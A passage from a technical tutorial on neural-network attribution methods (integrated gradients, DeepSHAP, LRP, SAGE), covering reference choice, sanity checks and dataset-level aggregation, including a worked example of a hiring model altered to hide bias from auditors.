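The expectation E averages over references x′ drawn from a distribution, usually the training data, and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Software estimates it by drawing k random pairs of a reference and a position and computing one gradient for each pair. Running IG with 50 steps for each of 100 references would take 5,000 gradients, whereas expected gradients might use 500.

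DeepSHAP computes DeepLIFT scores against each reference and averages them. With R references, it needs R backward passes:

DeepSHAPᵢ(x) = (1/R) × Σᵣ DeepLIFTᵢ(x; x′ᵣ)

The method aims to approximate Shapley values for the whole network by working through its smaller components, as Mamalakis and colleagues explain. It inherits DeepLIFT's rules, so even with averaging, the result can still depend on how the network is implemented.

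In both DeepSHAP and expected gradients, completeness means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output over the references. An input with an average prediction therefore gets scores that sum to about zero, even if some of them are large. DeepSHAP's sum is exact for the references it used, as long as its rules cover every layer. The sum in expected gradients is only an estimate, because the method also samples positions along the path at random.

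The average output over many references isn't the same as the output on an average reference. Suppose a model rates a patient's risk as (t − 37)², where t is body temperature, so a patient at 39°C has a risk of 4. If the references are two actual patients, one at 36°C and one at 38°C, each has a risk of 1, and comparing the 39°C patient with them gives temperature an average score of 3. Their average temperature is 37°C, where the risk is 0, so comparing the patient with a hypothetical person at that temperature gives a score of 4.

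Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients was further from completeness than integrated gradients for the same number of samples. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Scores from different references can also have opposite signs and cancel when averaged, as can scores from different inputs.

The evidence that averaging improves attributions is mixed. Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures on synthetic data, but the margins were small, for instance 3.73 against 3.67. Their significance test also treated the measures as independent, although all 18 used the same data and model. On real photographs, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives irrelevant background too much importance. One likely reason is that nearly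 every background pixel differs from the same pixel in most training images.

Choosing a distribution of references still means choosing which question to ask about the prediction, as in Merrick and Taly's loan example. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried noisy copies of the explained image as references. These copies still contain the object, so they suit questions about how the model responds to small changes, not about what the object contributed.

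### New ways of sampling, from 2026

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw their references from the straight line between an initial reference and the input. Starting IG at a fraction s of the way along uses only the gradients from s onwards. If s is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, a gradient at position α counts in a fraction α of the draws. The average is therefore ordinary IG with each gradient weighted by its position:

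(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This takes no more computation than IG. The scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the input and its average output along the line. Kamalov and colleagues prove that random noise in the gradients produces a third as much variance in these scores as in IG's, and confirm this on three simple functions.

But the weights also shrink the scores. For a linear function, every score halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former value, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the score. The method also brings back part of the saturation problem, because it gives the least weight to gradients near the initial reference. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, IG gives a score of 1 but path sampling gives 0.25. Kamalov and colleagues did not test the method on a trained network.

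Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace each point on the path with a distribution of inputs. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with random noise in every pixel, then gradually moves the centre of each pixel's distribution towards the pixel's actual value and narrows the spread. At each stage it estimates the model's average output over sampled images and credits each pixel with the change in that average that its own distribution causes.

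Reveal-IG was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure, like DiffID, adds and then removes pixels, but it ranks them by their positive scores alone. On this measure, with a ResNet-50 classifier, Reveal-IG reached 0.234, against 0.104 for Guided IG, 0.086 for expected gradients and 0.076 for IG. When the ranking ignored signs, Blur IG did slightly better than Reveal-IG, at 0.199 against 0.196.

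In a test that removes random sets of pixels, like that of Ancona and colleagues, Reveal-IG scored 0.080 and IG 0.020. This is a large relative gain, but both scores are close to zero, so neither method predicted the effects of removal well. In the same tests, expected gradients had no clear advantage over IG with a single all-zeros reference. Each method did better on two of the four measures for ResNet-50, and IG did better on all four for a second network.

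Reveal-IG did less well on tabular data, where KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing features, was better at predicting the direction of each feature's effect on all three datasets. Reveal-IG was also slower than IG. It took about 1.5 seconds per explanation on tabular data, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG, and about 1.1 seconds on images, compared with 0.165 seconds. Because some noise remains at the end of the path, its scores explain an average output near the input instead of the output on the input itself.

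### A test on a system with known equations

For most networks there is no correct attribution to compare with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a partial way around this by training a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, and its path traces two lobes. The network received the three variables and predicted their values 0.25 time units later, with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Since the equations were known, Higgs and colleagues could compute how the true system responds to small changes. They put these true derivatives into the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and IG to get three physical benchmarks that did not depend on the network.

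They then compared seven methods with the benchmarks at 500 states of the system. The methods formed three groups: the gradient alone; gradient times input and three versions of LRP; and IG and exact Shapley values. Each group agreed best with the benchmark built from its own formula. If one version of LRP is excluded, the sizes of the attribution scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching benchmark, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other attribution benchmark.

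Part of this gap probably comes from the different references. IG and the Shapley values used the average state, whereas gradient times input measures from zero. In the system's original units, the butterfly never reaches the zero state.

Higgs and colleagues also changed the reference while keeping the network and method fixed. With the average state as the reference, IG scored the two lobes roughly alike. With a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the reference, the scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. When they used nearby real states as references for Shapley values, the pattern of importance resembled the plain gradient's. A feature can therefore look important mainly because its value is far from the reference.

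Even with a matching benchmark, accurate forecasts didn't guarantee physically correct attributions. Agreement was weakest in the stable lobes, where the network forecast best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning how the variables affect one another. The poor agreement may therefore reflect what the network had learned rather than a fault in the attribution method. This setting is also far easier than a real weather model because it has only three inputs and exact equations.

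### A procedure for choosing

1. State the contrast in words, for example "Why did the model reject this applicant when it accepted those others?"
2. Choose a reference, or a set of references, that fits the contrast. Define it in the original units and apply the model's usual preprocessing.
3. Run the model on the reference and report the output. For a classifier, check that the reference favours no class unless the contrast calls for one, and look at it for traces of the object.
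4. List the features that have the same value in the input and the reference. Their scores are zero whatever the model does.
5. Repeat the attribution with several other references that fit the same contrast, such as different amounts of blur or a fresh sample of accepted applicants. Use the same references for every method and every input in a comparison.
6. Report how far the ranking changes, for example by giving the number of top-ten features that stay in the top ten and the rank correlation over all features. Report changes of sign as well.

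If the ranking changes a lot between references that fit the same contrast, the data don't support a firm ranking for that question. References for different contrasts, such as 1850–1880 and 2070–2100, may produce different rankings that are each right for their own question, and averaging those rankings would not answer either question.

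## Checking that an attribution reflects the model

Even with a well-chosen reference, the scores may not describe the model, because the code may contain an error or the method may return much the same map whatever the network has learned. A practitioner can start with the quick checks, which need only the model and the input, then randomise the model's weights, and finish with feature removal, whose results are the hardest to interpret.

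### The completeness gap

The quickest check is to measure the completeness gap, which usually comes from too few steps in IG or from a layer without a suitable rule in DeepLIFT. It helps to report the gap both as a raw difference and as a share of the change in output, because even a tiny error is a large percentage when the input and the reference have nearly the same output.

A small gap doesn't show that the scores divide the change correctly, but the total is still worth printing beside each map because the map doesn't show it. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), an early version of the randomisation tests described below, replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers. The output for the original label collapsed, and the sum of the IG scores fell towards zero with it. The maps didn't show this because the software scaled each one to the same brightness range.

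### Asking about a different class

The next check is to explain another class's logit using the same image and reference. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". The comparison should keep the signs of the scores and scale both maps to the same overall magnitude, because a map that only becomes stronger or weaker still shows the same pattern. The check is useless for a network with a single output for two classes, because one class's map is the negative of the other's.

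In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran this check on 200 validation images. They used the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared each image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

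Several methods, including guided backpropagation and common variants of LRP, scored very close to 1. The other methods, including DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, an LRP variant produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

### Why some maps ignore the class

The LRP variants that failed use the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, with α − β = 1. A popular setting is α = 1 and β = 0, which drops the negative contributions:

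Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ × Rⱼ

The plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. For a given input, the fractions in this formula form a matrix of non-negative numbers for each layer. Passing relevance back to the input multiplies these matrices together. Each column of the product shows how one unit of relevance from a neuron at the top spreads over the input features.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The left one sends 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while the right one sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If the top two neurons stand for "cat" and "dog" and the bottom two are pixels, the relevance spreads like this:

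| Layers passed | "Cat": left pixel, right pixel | "Dog": left pixel, right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 4 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 56.7%, 43.3% |

After four layers, the two classes have almost the same map. The product is approaching a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. Changing the class can then change the strength of the map but not its pattern. The scores still add up to the logit, apart from any share assigned to biases, so the completeness check doesn't detect the fault.

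In their proof, Sixt and colleagues track the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of them, which lie between the old columns, so the largest angle can't grow. Its cosine therefore never falls, and because it can't exceed 1, it must approach a limit. If that limit were below 1, the cosine would keep growing by at least a fixed factor and eventually exceed 1. The limit is therefore 1, and all the columns end up pointing the same way. The theorem applies only if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

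A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show how far its maps converge. In simulations with positive random matrices sized like VGG-16's layers, seven multiplications made the columns identical to within rounding error. Sixt and colleagues also sent five random relevance vectors per image back through the real networks. By the end, the vectors for each image had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under all the modified rules except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. The vectors also converged with α = 2 and β = 1, although that setting allows some negative numbers.

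DeepLIFT did not converge because it keeps negative weights in the calculation. The version that Sixt and colleagues analysed tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. When they blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Products of matrices with negative entries don't have to converge. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) keeps its columns at right angles however often it is multiplied by itself.

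Practitioners often use the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem. In VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but couldn't change which details stood out within a region. The mixed method can therefore produce different maps for different classes and still miss much of what the later layers do.

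In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain why the resulting maps look so much like the image. A ReLU switches off neurons whose weights point away from the input. If the backward pass also discards negative signals, the remaining weights add up to something close to the input. Zheng et al. prove this for a random network with one wide hidden layer, so even an untrained network can give a convincing outline of the object.

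Such maps can still be useful. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features may be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan. But the maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Randomising the weights

We can test whether the scores depend on what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random ones and computing them again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of an Inception classifier in 17 stages, starting from the output. They also tested small networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

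The gradient map changed substantially, while the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random, but they confirmed that the maps don't depend on the later layers.

IG gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Sundararajan and Taly traced the apparent similarity to two choices in the analysis, using digits and a black reference:

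- About 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, so they match the reference and score zero whatever the weights are. When the analysis ignores signs, these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1.
- IG multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so bright pixels tend to receive large scores even in a random network. With the black pixels left out, the correlation between unsigned scores levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gave almost the same figure, 0.42.

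A correlation of 0.4 between unsigned scores may therefore be no higher than the input alone would produce. To estimate what the input alone would produce, we can multiply its difference from the reference by two sets of random numbers and correlate the results. *GNN-VIEW* includes similar controls in its test. It randomises the weights with five different seeds, then compares the maps from the trained and random models with one another and with the input.

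Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps change when the model's weights are randomised, in agreement with Sixt and colleagues.

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. An attribution that reflects the connection between images and labels should differ between this network and a normally trained one. Many of IG's attributions changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see, so anyone looking only at the picture could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

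### What randomisation can't settle

An attribution method can pass a randomization-based sanity check by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise, unrelated to the image or the model, gets a nearly perfect result when SSIM is used to measure the change. Noisy gradient maps therefore have an advantage over smoother ones.

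A sound method may also give partly similar maps before and after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, even when the layers above are randomised. Large activations also tend to stay influential. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if two groups contain the same number of activations and those in one group are at least ten times as large, the other group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random positive output. In ResNets, skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, so the logits may change little.

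Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument explains why some similarity should remain after randomisation, but not why Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical maps for different classes.

A map can also fail to show changes inside the network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents LRP as a set of routes from the output back to the input and measures how far the routes change. In a vision transformer with random weights, the routes differed from the original ones almost as much as the routes of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, but the map still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original map.

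The result of comparing a trained network with a random one also depends on the task. The digit is the only object in a digit image, so a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one may both outline it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which they knew which object the network had to use. In one task, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that photograph when the network was trained, but highlighted both when its weights were random.

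This seems to contradict the earlier failures. One possible explanation is that training taught the early layers to ignore the irrelevant photograph, and guided backpropagation does reflect the early layers. Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

### Removing highly ranked features

A more direct check is to replace the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls, then do the same with an equal number of random features. If the ranking reflects the model, replacing the highest-scoring features should lower the output more.

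The scores and the effects of removal often disagree for good reasons. In the capped sum at (1, 1), for instance, IG gives each input 0.5, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied, including IG and DeepLIFT, can match the effects of removal for groups of inputs of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

Removal also creates inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph with hundreds of grey holes, so the output may fall because of the holes rather than the loss of the features. Filling the holes from a blurred copy of the image, as Binder and colleagues did, makes them less obvious but doesn't solve the problem. On this test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat IG, although guided backpropagation had done poorly under randomisation.

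### What retraining fixes and what it confuses

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their scores.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
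4. Repeat with different random starting weights and different shares of pixels. The original study trained five networks for each setting.

The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so such images now resemble its training data. In a test on artificial data, the researchers knew which features carried information and ranked them last. Accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

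However, the new network may not use the same features as the original. If the original recognised cats by their ears, the new one can learn to use their whiskers. Accuracy may then stay high even though the attribution correctly identified the ears. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about where the dataset holds useful information than about the particular model.

The holes can also reveal the label. If a method ranks all the pixels of a handwritten 3 highly, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the retrained network can use the positions of missing pixels as a cue. Smooth maps have another advantage because removing their top-ranked pixels takes out whole patches, while scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*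 (2023) finds that ROAR scores have a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

This may help explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On CIFAR-10, accuracy after retraining stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels had been removed, whether IG, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation had ranked them. Smoothing another method's maps improved that method's result. ROAR therefore doesn't distinguish IG, which responds to the later layers, from guided backpropagation, which largely ignores them.

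### Known answers and a recent comparison

We can avoid many of these difficulties by modifying the model so that we know the correct attribution. For example, if we set all of one feature's weights in the first layer to zero, the model can't use that feature, so its score must be zero. Correct code for IG or DeepLIFT passes this test. We can also use the small functions from earlier sections, such as the minimum of two numbers, to test how the code divides credit.

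Tasks based on known rules can test larger networks, but the results are less certain because the network may have learned a different rule. Higgs and colleagues' 2026 test on the Lorenz equations has this limitation, as do tests that plant a shortcut in the training data.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared IG and DeepLIFT on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They did not have known correct attributions to check against, so they tested the methods by removing features. They trained three kinds of network on three tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, and explained about 1,000 samples. A method scores well if removing the features it ranks highly lowers the predicted probability a lot and removing the others lowers it little.

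| Method | Pairs of model and task where it beat random scores | Pairs where it beat the other method |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 50 steps | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three cases, all on networks with attention, which compute how much weight to give each part of the input. Fan and colleagues suggest that when one part of such a network changes, other parts compensate, which hides the changed part's importance.

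The software may also have caused the poor results. Fan and colleagues provide their methods through PyHealth, whose version of DeepLIFT falls back on ordinary gradients for many attention operations, so the scores may not be complete. Checking the completeness gap would show whether they are. Until then, the results are a good reason to avoid this implementation for attention networks, but they don't show that DeepLIFT's rules are worse in general.

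### Small changes and altered models

Two almost identical inputs can have the same prediction but very different maps, because a small change to a photograph can move many ReLUs across their kinks. An attacker can search for pixel changes that alter the map while keeping the prediction steady. Sarpong and Commey report that these attacks can produce arbitrary maps with a negligible effect on the prediction.

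To check for this, we can add a little random noise to the input several times, keep the copies whose output barely changes, and compare their scores. This shows how unstable the scores usually are, but finding out how much an attacker could change them requires a deliberate search. One proposed defence replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve, which limits how quickly the gradient can change, but the scores then explain a slightly different model.

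A map can be stable without being accurate. In *Playing the Network Backward*, an LRP method was the least sensitive to small changes in the image, scoring 0.17 compared with 1.29 for the gradient. The same method's maps also changed least when the researchers randomised the transformer's weights.

Someone can also alter the model so that its explanations mislead. Sixt and colleagues cite a biased classifier that other researchers built to hide its bias from SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the input. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on these than on real ones.

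IG is vulnerable for the same reason. Take the removal company's hiring model, which accepts every man and rejects every woman. Let s be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let l be 1 for someone who can lift heavy loads and 0 for someone who can't. The honest form of the model is F = s. Its owner replaces this with

F = s + (l − s) × (1 − |l − s|)

For every real applicant, both features are 0 or 1, and F still equals s. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope of F is 1 for l and 0 for s, so for a man who can lift, IG gives lifting the whole score of 1 and sex a score of 0. The scores are complete and correctly describe the altered function along that line, but they hide the discrimination.

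Changing the man's sex and running the model again exposes it, because the output falls from 1 to 0. Explaining the decision for a man who can't lift also exposes it, because only his sex differs from the reference, so his sex must receive the whole score. An auditor should therefore choose some of the references and inputs without telling the model's owner in advance.

### From symptom to next check

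Even scores that pass all these checks can't show how a small change to the input would affect the output, because of the impossibility theorems. A failed check often has more than one possible cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| IG scores don't add up to the change in output | Too few steps | Double the steps and compare the scores feature by feature |
| DeepLIFT scores don't add up | A layer without a suitable rule | Add a rule for the layer, or use IG with the same reference |
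| Every class has the same map | The method discards negative contributions, or the picture hides signs | Compare signed scores, then repeat with IG |
| The map survives random weights | Shared zeros, the brightness of the input, or a method that ignores later layers | Keep the signs, leave out features equal to the reference, and compare with random numbers times the input |
| Removing top features barely changes the output | Saturation, redundant features or a wrong ranking | Remove features in groups |
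| Removing random features lowers the output just as much | The model is reacting to damaged inputs, or the ranking is wrong | Try other replacement values, then retrain |
| Accuracy stays high after removal and retraining | The remaining features carry the same information, or the ranking is wrong | Change the features in the original model |
| Slight noise changes the scores but not the output | The gradient jumps near the input | Report the spread of scores over many noisy copies |
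| A feature scores zero, but changing it alters the output | It equals its reference value, its effects cancel along the path, or someone has altered the model | Try other references and explain other inputs |

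## Averaging and ranking attributions over a dataset

Once the attributions for single inputs have passed these checks, the simplest way to describe the whole model is to compute scores for many inputs and summarise them feature by feature. The usual summaries each lose something different:

- The signed mean keeps the direction of each score, so positive and negative scores can cancel.
- The mean absolute value drops the signs first. It measures how strongly a feature moves the output, but not which way.
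- The class-wise mean averages the inputs of each class separately. Scores can still cancel within a class.
- A rank gives each feature's position within one input, and the analyst then combines the positions, for instance by taking their median. Inputs with large scores can't dominate, but the gaps between scores disappear. Scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give the same ranks as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

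Summaries of SHAP scores mostly use the mean absolute value. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that users usually get a ranking by size, with no direction and no measure of uncertainty.

### Three cases where the average misleads

Suppose f(a, b) = a × b, where each feature is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. With (0, 0) as the reference, IG splits the output equally, so each feature's attribution is ab/2.

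| Input | Output | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed mean attribution is 0 for both features, even though the model uses both. The mean absolute value avoids this problem, as does averaging within each class, which gives 0.5 for inputs with an output of 1 and −0.5 for the rest. But the signed and absolute means don't distinguish this model from the additive model (a + b)/2, which also has signed means of 0 and mean absolute values of 0.5. In the additive model, the effect of a doesn't depend on b.

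Plotting the score of a against its value distinguishes the two models. In the additive model, the score is always 0.5 when a equals 1. In the product model, it is 0.5 for half of those inputs and −0.5 for the rest. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses plots like this for a model that predicts the risk of death, and finds that the same high blood pressure reading raises the predicted risk more for younger people.

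The plot has to show individual inputs because, for the product, a curve through the average score at each value of a would be flat at zero. Curves work better when features act more or less separately. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive models to imitate neural networks, which gives one curve per feature. On a loan dataset, their best curves had a root-mean-square difference from the network's output of 1.71, compared with 4.83 for curves built from SHAP values.

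For the second case, suppose a rare mark contributes 1 to the output in a fifth of the images and nothing in the others, while another feature contributes 0.2 in every image.

| Summary | Mark in a fifth of images | Feature in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean of squared scores | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0 | 0.2 |

Both means rate the two features as equally important, the median gives the mark no importance, and squaring the scores makes the mark look five times as important as the other feature. Plotting one dot per input is safer, as is reporting how often a feature gets a large score along with the average size of those scores. *Explainable AI for Trees* used dot plots to show that many medical tests with low average importance mattered a great deal for a few people.

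In the third case, the choice of references alone makes the signed mean zero. In the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues, swapping the input and the reference reverses each feature's difference but leaves its average gradient unchanged, so the score changes sign:

IGᵢ(x; x′) = −IGᵢ(x′; x)

If an analyst explains every record in a dataset using every record in that dataset as a reference, each pair occurs in both orders and its two scores cancel. The mean signed attribution is then exactly zero for every feature, whatever the model. Expected gradients with references from the training data comes close to this, apart from sampling error. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule has the same problem, because swapping the input and reference leaves its multipliers unchanged. Class-wise means can avoid it, since the inputs then come from one class and the references from all classes.

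*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with the effects of removing internal features of a language model, using 100 sentences. Scores for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than averaged scores did, but they were no better at predicting which of the features active in a sentence mattered most.

### A feature can score zero everywhere and still matter

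The mean absolute value is zero only if every score is zero, so it seems safe to discard a feature with a value of zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it isn't, using a function on a ring of data points. A smaller example has the same fault. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let

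f(a, b) = a × (1 − 4b²)

On all four records, the output equals a. To explain (1, 0), SHAP fills in missing features from the data. If only a = 1 is known, b takes the values 0, 0, 1 and −1, and the output averages (1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1. If only b = 0 is known, or neither feature is, the output averages 0. Revealing a first changes the output by −1, and revealing it second changes the output by 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so a gets a score of 0 and b gets all the credit. The score of a is also 0 for the other three records.

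The cancellation relies on off-distribution inputs such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore shuffle each column of the data separately before computing scores, so that such combinations appear among the explained inputs. At (1, 1), feature a scores −2. They prove that if a feature scores zero on all the shuffled combinations, the output doesn't depend on it for any of them. A small average also limits how much removing the feature can change the output, for KernelSHAP as well as for exact values.

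### Fixed columns and moving objects

Averaging attributions assumes that a feature means the same thing in every input. This is true of a column in a table, which always holds one quantity, such as income. Brain researchers warp each scan to fit a standard template so that a given position refers to roughly the same anatomy in everyone, but *Atlas-free Brain Network Transformer* (2025) warns that averaging across people may still blur the boundaries between regions.

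Choices made before averaging also affect the result. *Rhamba* (2026), which introduces a model for brain activity scans, squares the IG scores and averages the maps over people and five training runs. Squaring removes the signs and gives more weight to rare large scores, as with the mark above. *Rhamba* also leaves out people the model misclassified, whose maps could be the most useful for finding a shortcut.

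*An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* averages IG scores within 55 brain regions and tests whether they differ between four diagnostic groups. Such differences come partly from the data. Even in a linear model, two groups' scores will differ wherever their brains differ and the weight isn't zero.

For ordinary photographs, an average map can be very misleading because objects appear in different places. Suppose an image is divided into 100 cells, and an object adds 1 to the output from whichever cell it occupies, with every cell equally likely. Its average contribution is 0.01 per cell. A watermark that adds only 0.1, but always from the same corner cell, averages 0.1 there. The corner stands out on the average map, although the object contributes ten times as much to each prediction.

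Words in a text have no fixed positions either, but analysts can collect each word's scores wherever it occurs, then either sum or average them. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) note in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that a sum favours common words such as "the", whose noisy scores add up, while an average can put a word that occurred once at the top of the list.

### Integrated Gradient Correlation

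Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, propose a summary for data with fixed positions that connects the scores to how well the model predicts. It multiplies each attribution by the amount by which the true answer y exceeds its mean, then averages over the dataset:

IGCⱼ = E[IGⱼ(x) × (y − μ_y)] / (σ_f × σ_y)

Here μ_y is the mean of the true answers, and σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true answers. IGⱼ is feature j's score averaged over references drawn from the dataset.

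The IGC scores of all the features add up to the correlation between the predictions and the truth. By completeness, an input's IG scores sum to its prediction minus a constant. The constant drops out because its product with y − μ_y averages to zero, leaving the covariance of the predictions and the truth. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.

The weighting prevents the cancellation in the product example. If the true answer is ab, each feature's score is positive when the answer is above average and negative when it is below. Each feature therefore has an IGC of 0.5, and the two add up to a correlation of 1. Users can also add up the scores within any region to get that region's share of the correlation, which they can't do with ranks.

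Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of someone looking at it. Its predictions correlated with the true contrast at 0.56. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had strongly positive attribution scores, while the next areas, V2 to V4, had negative ones. Removing V2 to V4 wouldn't necessarily improve the predictions. Lelièvre and Chen think the network uses V2 and V3 to correct overestimates from V1, but they did not test this by removing them.

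Lelièvre and Chen also applied the method to handwritten digits, which sit in the middle of the image. Some of the highest scores lay outside the strokes, for example in the empty centre of a 0. A black reference would have given that centre a score of zero, but here the references were other digits, many of which have ink there. They say the method doesn't suit a class like "cat", since a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph.

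### Contribution to the output or to accuracy

A feature can move the output a lot without making it more accurate. SAGE, a method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, measures the contribution to accuracy. For a set of features S, let

v(S) = loss of the average prediction − loss when the model has only the features in S

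The loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. SAGE gives each feature its Shapley value for v, so the scores add up to the total reduction in loss. A negative score means the feature makes the predictions worse.

Suppose a model computes (u + s)/2, where u is a genuine sign of disease and s is a hospital's mark on the scan. Both are 1 or −1, and the true label equals u. In the biased test data, the mark always agrees with the disease. In the balanced data, the two are unrelated. For the balanced data and squared error:

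- The average prediction is 0, with a loss of 1.
- With u alone, the loss is 0.25, so v = 0.75.
- With s alone, the loss is 1.25, so v = −0.25.
- With both, the loss is 0.5, so v = 0.5.

The SAGE score of s is ½(−0.25) + ½(0.5 − 0.75) = −0.25.

| Summary | Biased data: u, s | Balanced data: u, s |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of IG, zero reference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean absolute value of IG, zero reference | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
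| IGC | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0 |
| SAGE | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, −0.25 |

The model and the mean absolute value are the same in both columns. SAGE gives the mark half the credit on the biased data because the mark helps there, but shows that it is harmful on the balanced data. IGC falls to 0 for the mark, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence that the model doesn't use it.

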